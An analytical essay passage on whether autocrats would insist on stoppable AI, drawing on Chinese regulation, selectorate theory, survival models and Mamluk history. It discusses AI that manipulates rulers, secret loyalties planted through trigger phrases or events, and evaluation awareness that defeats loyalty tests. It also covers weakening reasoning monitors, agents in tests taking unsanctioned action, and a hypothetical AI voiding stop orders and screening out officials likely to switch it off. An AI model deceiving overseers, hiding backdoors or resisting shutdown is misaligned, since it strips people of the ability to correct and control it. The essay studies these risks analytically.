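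Officials at China's internet regulator have also tested models themselves, questioning those from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba about Xi's leadership, human rights and Taiwan, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 80 Level's *China to Restrict AI Chatbots If They Aren't Socialist Enough*. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a benchmark from a state-linked academy that contains 400,000 Chinese prompts.

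Woo (2025) wrote in the Wall Street Journal article *China is worried AI threatens party rule* that Beijing was taking these extraordinary steps because chatbots might lead people to question the Party. Authorities said they had removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content in three months. They had also added AI to the national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But people familiar with the government's thinking told Woo that it did not want to regulate so heavily that China became second-tier in AI.

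Woo's report is good evidence that Beijing sees AI as a possible threat to its rule and acts on that fear. But none of the standard's 31 risks is that an AI will exceed its permissions or resist shutdown. The omission is unsurprising because the standard covers services that generate content for the public, but it means that strict chatbot rules do not show that the Party insists on AI that can be stopped.

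### From words to actions

Some of China's skill at controlling chatbots should transfer to AI agents, which use software and machines to carry out tasks. Regulators already know which companies build the models, can demand tests before release, and can punish executives who evade them. The standard also requires companies to check regularly for backdoors, hidden triggers that change what a model does. Agents often act by writing commands, so a filter that reads a chatbot's answers could in principle read an agent's commands too. Political filtering has also not made Chinese models useless. Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, which excerpts the Journal's report, describes them scoring well in international rankings for coding and other skills while censoring answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

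The 90 percent pass mark applies to a model's raw answers. Keyword filters and human monitors then catch some of the unacceptable ones, and censors can delete a bad answer after a few people have seen it. But an agent that takes twenty steps, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being acceptable, has only about a 12 percent chance of completing all twenty without a fault. Some of those faults, such as a deleted database or a drone strike, would be irreversible.

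Actions are also harder than words to judge one at a time. A censor can usually recognize a forbidden slogan from the words alone, but a command to restart a server may be routine in some circumstances and defeat a shutdown order in others. A list of 10,000 forbidden words would not have caught the two agents in Sahoo and Shenk's example, since neither did anything forbidden.

Perez found a similar difference in reports of real harm. Two language models from rival laboratories classified about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 cases that Perez kept, nobody stopped the AI. Where someone could have, people dealing with harms involving information mostly had some practical means to intervene but no clear legal authority to use it. For physical harms and agents, they mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop the system. The classification depends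 on how well the language models judged what might have happened, and public incident reports are not a representative sample.

If the pattern holds, China's greatest advantage, its authority over AI companies, is in the area where agents pose the smaller problem. Beijing has ample authority over these companies, and more would not help an engineer halt an agent running in several places at once. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where it can be halted. An autocrat who imposed this duty would have to trust many more people with the power to stop agents.

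## Why a ruler might prefer autonomous AI believed to be loyal

According to premise 5, rulers will demand controllable AI at home. The main objection is that an autocrat compares an AI with the people it would replace, who are already dangerous to him. An AI that nobody can stop might turn on him, but so might a guard commander. Making the AI controllable also means giving someone the means to control it, which that person could use against the ruler. He might therefore prefer loyal autonomous AI, meaning autonomous AI that he believes will serve his interest.

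### People who can refuse

Security forces restrain the government they serve in two ways, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could gradually lose influence as AI takes over their work. If a government mistreats its soldiers, or the part of the population they come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse orders. Even a totalitarian state faces both dangers, because it needs people to staff its security forces.

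Civil officials can resist a ruler more quietly. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) describes bureaucrats who drag their feet, leak and refuse to cooperate as long-standing protectors of democracy, and warns that autocrats will use AI surveillance to root them out. An autocrat would see these bureaucrats as the reason his orders aren't carried out.

A ruler can use AI to watch his henchmen or to replace them. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) draws this distinction while summarizing an essay Gunitsky wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. Watching is cheap because, as the American think tank CNAS (2020) pointed out, nobody has to pay software to read text messages. But officials can resist being watched. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700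 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

Replacing people with AI avoids the risk that they will defy the ruler. Margarita Simonyan, who heads the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news anchors do not exist, need no salary and will never have their homes searched by the police. Such anchors will also never interrupt the news with an antiwar sign, as Marina Ovsyannikova did on Russian television in 2022.

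### How AI could take their place

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains how a leader could replace human supporters with an AI workforce that is "singularly loyal", meaning that it obeys one person or a small group. The paper is mainly about seizing power, but a ruler could use the same methods to keep it.

A ruler who wanted loyal AI would first have developers build the loyalty into the systems. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to ask for military AI that obeys him. Forethought expects that officials and the press in a democracy would object, but that a war or an emergency would weaken their objections. An autocrat would face fewer objections from the start.

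Office work could be automated next, since it needs no robots. AI systems could replace the officials who now run surveillance, censorship and propaganda and identify political opponents. Governments are already talking about automating much of their work, though not necessarily for this purpose. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace about half of the country's officials. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that autonomous agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

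Soldiers are harder to replace, but the ruler would not have to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for a successful coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. A small force can also be enough to defend a ruler, as Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard was in 1980. Saddam's tribe was too small to fill an army, but a ruler could manufacture as many armed drones as he could pay for.

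Once machines did most of the country's work, strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Eventually the ruler could replace even his closest allies with machines.

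However, the allies might anticipate this. A general who expects machines to replace his division next year has a reason to stage a coup this year, while he still commands it. A ruler may therefore be in the most danger when he is halfway through replacing his allies. Chinese officials weakened Zero Trust even though it only monitored them.

The later steps require AI far more advanced than anything that existed when Forethought published its report. If such AI were both able and obedient, a ruler would escape the trade-off between loyalty and competence. He could stop giving loyalists jobs that need competent people. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) explains this common practice as a way for dictators to survive. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems, unlike human officials, "do not form independent power bases", but only "if successfully controlled".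 A ruler who gives up the means of controlling his AI cannot be sure that this condition will hold.

### Fewer supporters to pay

Selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, gives a ruler a reason to want fewer supporters even when nobody is plotting against him. The *selectorate* is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the members whose support he needs to stay in power. A democratic leader needs so many supporters that public goods, such as roads and schools, are the cheapest way to satisfy them. An autocrat needs few, so he can pay them directly.

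In a simple version of the theory, the state has revenue $R$, the selectorate has $S$ members and the winning coalition has $W$. A challenger offers to divide the revenue among his own coalition, so each member would get $R/W$. But a supporter who deserts the ruler has only a $W/S$ chance of a place in the new coalition. His expected gain from deserting is therefore

$$\frac{R}{W}\times\frac{W}{S}=\frac{R}{S}$$

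The ruler has to pay each of his $W$ supporters slightly more than this, and he keeps the rest.

Imagine a state with revenue of $10 billion, whose ruler needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of 100,000. Each supporter could expect to gain $100,000 by deserting, so the ruler needs to spend a little over $100 million to keep them all. If AI reduced the number of supporters he needs to 50, he would spend only about $5 million and have 950 fewer people to fear.

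This calculation assumes that the 50 are as easy to replace as the 1,000 were. If they have to be AI engineers, and only 100 people in the country can do the job, the selectorate shrinks to 100. Each engineer could expect $100 million from a challenger, so the ruler would have to spend about $5 billion. Relying on fewer people might therefore leave him worse off if he cannot replace them.

Russia's treatment of its technology workers suggests that rulers understand how much they depend on skilled staff. When IT specialists began leaving the country after February 2022, the government deferred their conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidized their mortgages. Gunitsky explains that a regime cannot know in advance which engineers it will need or train new ones quickly, so it has to keep all of them.

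The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that selectorate theory exaggerates how much supporters lose when a ruler falls. She argues that many hold power because of their seniority or ability and would keep it under his successor. If she is right, human supporters are less dependable than the theory implies, and a ruler has more reason to replace them with AI.

### The people who would remain

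AI surveillance can identify a ruler's opponents, but someone still has to arrest them. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that autocrats therefore rely on henchmen, who can shirk, defect or disobey.

Surveillance may even increase the need for enforcers. Lian explains in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that any system that predicts who is dangerous makes mistakes. A system that flags people readily will flag more innocent people and provoke a backlash, while a more selective one will miss more real threats. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are plotting against the regime, and a system catches 99 percent of plotters but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. The ruler would need a large police force to question them all, and many of the officers would know someone on the list.

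Surveillance works better against the ruler's own officers, because there are fewer of them. In a corps of 5,000 with 20 plotters, the same system would flag nearly all the plotters and about 50 innocent officers. A small guard could arrest everyone flagged, although the purge might lead some of their friends to start plotting.

Lian's argument is strongest against a regime that has cameras and software but no machines that can make arrests. Armed robots would close much of that gap, but the ruler would then depend on the people who build and maintain them. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and later sold the throne. The engineers decide which warnings reach the ruler, and their work is too technical for him to judge. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on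 his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler who relied on software for such news could miss the start of a revolt if an engineer delayed the alerts by a few hours.

A more autonomous AI would reduce this danger. A system that maintains and updates itself needs fewer engineers, so fewer people could betray the ruler. But those engineers are largely the same people who would notice if the AI started to go wrong, so dismissing them also makes him less safe from the AI.

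### A model of the choice

The risk a ruler should accept from the AI depends on the risk he already faces from people. The simple model below illustrates this with invented numbers.

A ruler who relies on human guards has a probability $h$ of losing power to other people in a given year. If he relies on loyal autonomous AI instead, people still remove him with probability $c$, because he has not replaced all of them and foreign enemies remain. There is also a probability $m$ that the AI itself turns on him. If these two dangers are independent, he is safer with the AI when

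$$(1-c)(1-m)>1-h$$

or, solving for the risk from the AI, when

$$m<\frac{h-c}{1-c}$$

Let $c$ be 1 percent. A ruler whose guards leave him with a yearly risk of 6 percent has only a 54 percent chance of lasting ten years, so he should accept an AI that has up to about a 5 percent chance of turning on him each year. A ruler with a yearly risk of 1.5 percent has an 86 percent chance of lasting ten years, and he should accept only up to about 0.5 percent from the AI.

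He could also choose controllable AI. Assume that it never turns on him by itself, and that his only risk is a 3 percent chance each year that someone who holds a key seizes it and removes him. Autonomous AI is then safer than controllable AI if $m$ is below about 2 percent. The table gives the highest value of $m$ at which autonomous AI is the ruler's safest choice.

| Yearly risk with human guards | Highest acceptable $m$ if guards are the only alternative | Highest acceptable $m$ if he can also choose controllable AI |
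|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 2.0% |

The middle column suggests that the least secure rulers will tolerate the most risk from AI, but the right-hand column shows that this holds only up to a point. Once a ruler's guards are more dangerous than controllable AI, he should replace them in any case, and which kind of AI he should choose depends on how far he trusts the people with the keys, no longer on how disloyal the guards are.

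An insecure ruler probably trusts key-holders less than a secure one does, because he has to choose them from the same elite as his guards. If key-holders are always half as dangerous as guards, the ruler in the last row faces a 5 percent risk from controllable AI and should prefer autonomous AI as long as $m$ is below about 4 percent. Insecure rulers would therefore still tolerate more risk from AI than secure ones do, but by a smaller margin than the middle column implies.

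The objection to premise 5 thus depends on how safe a ruler can make controllable AI for himself. If the risk from key-holders fell from 3 percent to 1.5 percent, even the least secure ruler in the table should reject autonomous AI unless $m$ were below about 0.5 percent.

### Whether rulers would accept the risk

A ruler does not know the value of $m$, but he has reason to think it is above zero. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran one cybersecurity test 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. These results show that current AI agents sometimes pursue a task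 in ways that nobody authorized, but they are not an estimate of $m$, because the agents were not guarding anyone.

A ruler who is unsure of $m$ might still choose the AI. If he thinks $m$ is equally likely to be zero or 8 percent, he should treat it as 4 percent for the coming year, which is still below the 5 percent that the insecure ruler would accept in place of his guards. A bigger problem is that his estimate may be too low. The engineers who sell him the system want him to buy it, and his officials may be afraid to give him bad news.

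The risk may also grow as the AI becomes more capable or takes over more of the state. Suppose that $m$ is 0.5 percent in the first year and doubles every year. The insecure ruler would still accept the 4 percent risk in the fourth year, but not the 8 percent risk in the fifth. At that point he should go back to human guards, but he has dismissed them, and the AI may not let him shut it down. A ruler who expects the risk to rise therefore has reason to keep some means of stopping the AI, even if a traitor might use it, though an old or sick ruler may not care about a risk that is years away.

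The model also treats every way of losing power as equally bad. Some deposed rulers go into exile with their money, whereas an AI that turned on its ruler might kill him, his family and much of the country. If he considers this twice as bad as a coup, the risk he will accept falls from 5 percent to about 2.5 percent. But a ruler who expects his successors to execute him has less to lose by gambling on AI. Violent repression makes that expectation more likely, so brutal and insecure rulers may be the most willing to gamble.

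The ruler's colleagues have reason to accept less risk than he does. In an institutionalized regime, the party or royal family can survive a coup against its leader, but it might not survive an AI that turned on the whole government. If his colleagues consider that ten times as bad as a coup, they should accept only about a 0.5 percent risk of it where the ruler would accept 5 percent. They would also be among the people the AI was replacing. A strong party or army therefore has good reason to stop its leader from acquiring the AI, and the objection to premise 5 is most convincing for personalist regimes, where nobody can stop him.

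### Guards with nobody else to serve

Rulers have long looked for guards who depend on them alone. Some have hired foreigners, who have few local allies and so find it harder to take power for themselves. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard. Gunitsky writes that in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars to a company run by Erik Prince, an American military contractor, for a foreign battalion that could put down revolts.

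The Mamluks of medieval Egypt were a more extreme example. Rulers and commanders bought them as enslaved children from outside the Muslim world, mostly Turks from the Central Asian steppes. They converted to Islam and grew up in barracks, where they learned to see their master as a father and one another as brothers. After training them, their masters freed them and gave them posts in the army or at court. Rulers preferred them to freeborn soldiers, whose first loyalty might be to their own families.

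Al-Salih Ayyub had about 1,000 Mamluks by 1229. After becoming sultan of Egypt in 1240, he promoted many of them and paid for them by seizing estates from his predecessors' commanders. Historians disagree about their loyalty. Stephen Humphreys thinks they were faithful enough that their growing power did not threaten him, while Winslow Clifford thinks they had become partly independent. In 1249, al-Salih ordered his brother killed. Most of those he approached refused, but four agreed.

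Al-Salih died later that year, still sultan, while a Crusader army was invading Egypt. His son Turanshah succeeded him and began giving important positions to his own followers at the Mamluks' expense. The Mamluks helped defeat the Crusaders, who surrendered in April 1250. Less than four weeks later, Mamluk officers killed Turanshah. Mamluks took power that year and ruled Egypt until the Ottoman conquest in 1517.

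The timing fits McMahon and Slantchev's model, in which soldiers have less to gain from a coup while a strong enemy threatens the country. The timing was similar in 1260, when the Mamluk sultan Qutuz made peace with a rival Mamluk regiment to fight the Mongols together. They won, and members of that regiment killed Qutuz soon afterward.

Al-Salih's choice of guards arguably worked for him, since he kept his throne until he died, but the guards later killed his son and successor. A ruler who cares mainly about his own lifetime might take the same risk with AI. The choice is harder for a ruler who wants to leave power to an heir. If the AI is loyal only to him, his heir will inherit an armed force with no reason to obey. If someone can transfer its loyalty, that person may do so while the ruler is still alive.

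An AI need not behave as the Mamluks did, since they had careers and estates that Turanshah could threaten, and an AI might want nothing of the kind. But the Mamluks were also a thousand different people, so when al-Salih gave an order that most of them rejected, he could still find four who would carry it out. If his guards had been copies of a single AI model, they would probably all have obeyed or all have refused. Such guards would be less likely to split into factions, but if they turned on the ruler, he might have no loyal ones left.

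## Whether a ruler can tell loyal AI from AI that only appears loyal

A ruler who replaces his guards with AI has to decide how far to trust it before it has had a chance to betray him. According to premise 4, rulers will recognize in time that AI beyond human control is a rival. But an AI that is waiting for an opportunity to turn on its ruler might behave for years exactly like one that never would. Human guards pose the same problem, and rulers have often misjudged them.

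### Harari's argument

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI will make such misjudgments more dangerous. In *Nexus* (2024), he writes that dictators are probably the weakest spot in humanity's defenses against AI. He argues that an AI could take power more easily by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius" than by breaking out of a laboratory.

The Roman emperor Tiberius moved to Capri in AD 26 and left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, to run affairs in Rome. Sejanus controlled much of the news that reached the island, and he turned Tiberius against members of his own family. Tiberius had Sejanus executed in 31. According to the historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia had warned him about Sejanus in a letter carried by a trusted slave.

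In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari told Gardels that no Roman emperor ever fell to a democratic revolution, but powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. In a dictatorship all information is supposed to flow to one person, so anyone who controls that person controls the state. Autocrats tend to be paranoid, and courtiers have long exploited this. An AI subordinate would be far more powerful than the ruler, and Harari thinks that for it, manipulating a paranoid ruler would be "like stealing candy from a baby".

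Rome is a poor guide to the danger from crowds, since revolts now remove far more autocrats than they once did. Harari also gives no example of an AI manipulating a head of state, but suspicion could make a ruler more dependent on an AI. For example, if the system that reads his officers' messages flags the interior minister as a plotter, the ruler might arrest him. When no coup follows, the ruler may take this as proof that the AI was right, even though an innocent minister wouldn't have attempted a coup either. He will then believe the next report more readily, and with the minister in prison, there will be one fewer person who might question it.

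Harari advises such rulers not to rush to embrace AI. His argument supports premise 3, that AI beyond human control would be a rival power center. But it undermines premise 4, because a ruler who is easy to manipulate is a poor judge of whether anyone is manipulating him.

### Whether democracies are harder to capture

Harari believes that dictatorships are far more vulnerable to AI than democracies. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he said that even an AI that learned to manipulate the US president might face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and nonprofits.

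The number of people an AI would have to deceive matters. If it has an even chance of deceiving each of five institutions that judge independently, it will deceive all five only about 3 percent of the time. If all five get their information from the same AI model, however, its chance could be close to 50 percent. Sahoo and Shenk note that monitors built from related models tend to share errors.

The legal scholar Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that neither kind of state can hold autonomous AI to account. Companies sell AI to government departments by promising efficiency, and the departments come to depend on it. One of his examples is the American data company Palantir, whose chief technology officer said in 2021 that it aimed to become the US government's "central operating system". An AI embedded this deeply would already be doing the work that Congress is supposed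 to oversee, so it would not have to win Congress over.

Veitch's case is philosophical, and he does not measure how often oversight fails. But it shows that Harari's claim assumes Congress, the courts and the press would notice there was something to oppose. They are still more likely to notice than their counterparts in a dictatorship, because an opposition politician or a journalist gains by exposing a failure in the president's AI, whereas someone who exposes a failure in a dictator's AI may go to prison. Harari is therefore probably right, as long as these institutions keep sources of information that do not pass through the same AI. A strong party committee in an autocracy could give some of the same protection.

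### What reaches the ruler

A ruler rarely sees his AI systems at work. He learns about them from officials whose careers depend on what they report. Jason Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how this corrupts data in autocracies. Local officials suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. The companies that sell surveillance software may also overstate its reliability. The information that reaches leaders looks precise, so they may wrongly believe it is accurate.

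In 2022, depositors caught up in a banking scandal in the Chinese province of Henan tried to travel to a protest. Local officials reportedly turned their Covid health codes red, which stopped them from traveling. The codes were supposed to show the risk of infection, but an official in Beijing could not have told from a red code alone whether its owner was sick or had tried to join a protest.

The head of a police department has similar reasons to hide the faults of its AI. If the AI ignores an order to stand down, he can report a network failure. If he reports disobedience, his superiors may ask why he bought the system.

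Even a ruler with honest officials could lose control without noticing. Sahoo and Shenk describe a situation in which officials "keep signatures" while machine-run infrastructure determines which policies are feasible. For example, an AI might screen 200 officers for the job of police chief in the capital and send the ruler three names. He picks one and signs the appointment. If the AI had rejected everyone likely to switch it off, he would see only three well-qualified candidates. To discover the pattern, he would need somebody else to review the other 197 files.

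Sahoo and Shenk hold that a leader has effective control only if he can form an accurate view of the situation, issue an order that the system recognizes as his, see it take effect in time, and verify the result with evidence that does not come entirely from the system. In their model government, one AI agent can void a stop order by flagging the official who issued it, but the official record still shows the order as accepted, so officials would see no reason to reissue it. People may also stop giving orders they expect the system to reject, and then no open conflict will reveal who is in charge.

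A ruler can protect himself by keeping separate channels of information, such as the one that carried Antonia's letter. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan addressed the country through a video call to a television presenter, which let him contradict the plotters' claim to have won. Such claims matter because officers act on their expectations about which side will win, as research on coups in Ghana found. An AI that ran both a ruler's intelligence reports and his communications could hide a coup from him while telling his officers that it had already succeeded.

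### Engineers with a secret loyalty

The people who built an AI are best placed to vouch for its loyalty to a ruler, but they may have built it to serve someone else. An AI has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately given it a hidden disposition to serve them instead of its apparent master. Such an AI obeys the ruler in everything until the person it secretly serves needs it to act for them.

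An engineer could try to give the AI a secret loyalty during training by rewarding it for obeying the ruler in ordinary circumstances and for obeying the engineer whenever a certain phrase appears. The phrase could be short enough to remember, such as six random words from a list of 2,000. There are $2{,}000^6$, or about $6.4\times10^{19}$, such phrases, so a tester who tried a million every second would need about two million years to try them all. The engineer could also use an event as the trigger, such as the ruler's death or a state of emergency, so that nobody would have to contact the AI.

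Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups warns that secret loyalties could spread as AI does more of the work of building new AI. A secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to its successors, and the engineers who maintained them might not know.

The ruler could ask a second team to check the first team's work. But inspectors skilled enough to find a well-hidden loyalty are probably also skilled enough to plant one, so the trade-off between loyalty and competence applies to them too. Inspectors from a rival agency are biased because they gain influence by declaring the other agency's AI disloyal, whether or not it is.

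If an engineer has planted a secret loyalty in an AI, at least one person knows about it, and the ruler can offer a reward or a pardon to anyone who informs on her. But an AI might instead have acquired aims in training that nobody intended, in which case the ruler has no conspirator to bribe.

### Fear and punishment

Rulers also control people through fear. A general who plots a coup risks his life and often his family's safety. Veitch argues that such threats are useless against autonomous AI, because no court can jail a program and it can quickly relocate, change or multiply. It also lacks the loyalty, honor and willingness to make sacrifices that strong states cultivate in their servants. He concludes that machine loyalty would be, in human terms, "no loyalty at all".

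He may be right about what an AI feels, but a ruler mainly cares about what it does. Developers can retrain an AI that disobeys, which nobody can do to a general. But they can only correct the disloyalty they see. If they penalize every sign of it, the AI may become loyal, or it may learn to hide the signs, as officers do under a ruler who shoots critics.

If an AI wanted to keep running, a threat to delete it might influence its behavior. But the same desire would give it a motive to act against anyone who could delete it. Rulers already face this problem with generals, since a commander who expects a purge may strike first.

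Fear motivates engineers, but it can also keep them quiet. An engineer who notices that an AI has started to ignore minor instructions has good reason to say nothing if the penalty for building a disloyal AI is prison. The ruler would learn more if he promised to spare engineers who report faults early, but he will struggle to convince them if he has jailed people for lesser offences.

### False alarms and missed threats

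Even with honest testers, a ruler has to decide how much evidence of disloyalty is enough. A lower threshold for suspicion catches more real threats but also flags more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma. In the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, Anastasopoulos says there is "no perfect setting".

A ruler who tests AI would face a choice similar to the one that arises in the surveillance of citizens. A hypothetical government has 2,000 AI systems that different offices have adapted to their own needs, and ten of them are secretly loyal to somebody else. Testers score each system for suspicious behavior before renewing its access to weapons and police files. The table uses invented error rates for three thresholds. The low threshold catches 90 percent of disloyal systems and wrongly flags 10 percent of loyal ones.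 The medium threshold catches 60 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent, and the high threshold catches 30 percent and wrongly flags 0.1 percent.

| Threshold for raising an alarm | Disloyal systems caught | Disloyal systems missed | Loyal systems wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1 | 199 |
| Medium | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| High | 3 | 7 | 2 |

At the low threshold, about 96 percent of the alarms are false, and switching off every flagged system would shut down a tenth of the government's AI. At the high threshold, most alarms are real, but seven disloyal systems keep their access, and one of them may be guarding the palace. The ruler cannot calculate which threshold is best for him because he does not know how many disloyal systems there are.

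Anastasopoulos and Lian find that regimes swing between the two errors, a pattern they call threshold whiplash. China enforced strict Covid controls for nearly three years, then abruptly relaxed them in December 2022 after nationwide protests. A ruler might similarly ignore warnings about his AI for years, shut down half of it after a scare, and switch it back on when the ports stop working.

In their view, better AI cannot remove the dilemma, because real threats are rare and citizens learn what the system looks for and change their behavior. The rarity of threats should matter less when the suspects are machines. Falsely suspected people get angry, and the police have to question each of them, but testers can examine a suspect AI again. If a second test at the low threshold made errors independently of the first, it would cut the 199 false alarms to about 20 and still catch eight of the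 ten disloyal systems. But adaptation may be a greater problem, because a capable AI might work out what the testers are looking for faster than citizens do.

### What copying and inspection can add

A ruler can make a thousand copies of an AI and offer each one a different bribe, which he cannot do with a general. His testers can also stage an invasion, a palace coup or his death, restore the AI to its earlier state, and repeat the event with one detail changed.

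Simulated testing could give a ruler better evidence of loyalty than any army has given. In the survival model, the most secure ruler should accept an AI only if its yearly risk of turning on him is below about 0.5 percent. Suppose testers put 600 copies through one simulated year each, and none turns on him. If the runs were independent and the real yearly risk were 0.5 percent or more, the chance of that result would be less than 5 percent.

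The inference holds only if the AI behaves in the simulations as it would in the palace. Some models can recognize that they are being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness). *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the study of what happens inside AI models, discusses this behavior in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential case. An AI that recognized all 600 simulations could pass every one and still betray the ruler. The simulations would also almost certainly omit the engineer's six words.

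Testers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but this check is becoming less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, likewise finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI are weakening.

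The alternative is to look inside the model. An AI model turns a question into an answer through many layers of calculation, and interpretability researchers try to work out what the intermediate numbers represent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through this calculation. They report, as an early result, that a new version reveals intermediate reasoning steps more reliably, mostly because it discards noisy data.

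A ruler's testers might use such a tool while asking an AI whom it would obey during a coup. If the AI answered "the president" while the lens kept showing the army chief, they would have reason to investigate but not proof of disloyalty, because a loyal AI might also represent the army chief internally when asked about coups.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to work that can improve safety now or within 18 months. Its tools already support some of the monitors on Anthropic's deployed models, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defense. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. Anthropic's researchers also investigate incidents after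 they happen, including cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, but such an investigation would come too late for a ruler whose guards had already turned on him.

Inspection also requires access to the model. A ruler who rents a foreign AI over the internet can usually test its answers but cannot see its internal activity. If he runs a downloaded model on his own computers, his engineers can look inside it, but he still has to rely on them to report truthfully what they find.

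### Which mistake is likelier

With these methods, a careful government could learn more about an AI than about any general, but not yet enough to be sure the AI is loyal. Whether a ruler trusts his AI too much or too little will depend partly on who can order tests and who dares to report a failure. There is little direct evidence on how regimes differ in this respect, so any answer has to rest mainly on their incentives.

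In a personalist regime, the ruler is more likely to trust an AI too much than too little, even if he is deeply suspicious. He is used to suspecting people, whose ambitions he understands. An AI shows none of the warning signs he knows, such as a desire for land or relatives in the army, and it passes every test that his engineers show him. An official who warned him about it would be admitting a failure or accusing a rival, and each year without an incident makes the AI look safer. The ruler will probably become too suspicious only after a failure that nobody can hide, and by then he may have dismissed the guards who could replace the AI.

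Excessive suspicion is more likely in an institutionalized regime, at least at first. Each faction has reason to fear that the AI secretly serves another, and a party committee or a council of princes may be strong enough to insist on more tests. As a result, the regime may reject some useful and loyal systems. Excessive trust would become a greater danger if every faction came to see the AI as the party's own and relied on it for information, because nobody would then have independent grounds to doubt it.

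Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for institutionalized regimes than for personalist ones. A ruler whom nobody can restrain has the strongest reasons to rely on an autonomous AI for his security, but is also the least likely to hear if it starts to disobey.

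## How authoritarian governments have treated autonomous AI at home

If premise 5 is right, a ruler who sees uncontrolled AI as a rival will require that people be able to stop the AI in his country. China is the best test, because it builds some of the world's most capable models and its officials have written at length about losing control of them. Russia and the United Arab Emirates help show whether China is typical.

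Two Chinese bodies produced most of the relevant documents. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and AI. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which works under the CAC's guidance, writes cybersecurity standards.

| Date | Measure | Issued by | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | None; technical guidance |
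| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | TC260 and the national computer emergency response center | None; technical guidance |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry | Instructs officials; sets no penalties for companies |
| July 2026 | Speech on AI | Xi Jinping | Not law, but officials treat it as direction |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | TC260 | None; technical guidance |

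### Human control in Chinese policy

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) ends its list of risks with the possibility that AI will acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans". It covers this in a single sentence under ethical risks, after discrimination and changes to the social order. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, noted in *AI Safety in China #17* that few of the framework's technical measures addressed such dangers.

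The 2025 version made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes its warning that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence and end up "vying with humanity for control". This time TC260 also proposed remedies. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, list "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and a system of human control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds another, that developers should be able to return a model to an earlier version.

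Companies can legally ignore this advice, but it could become binding. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labeling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States does with similar guidance.

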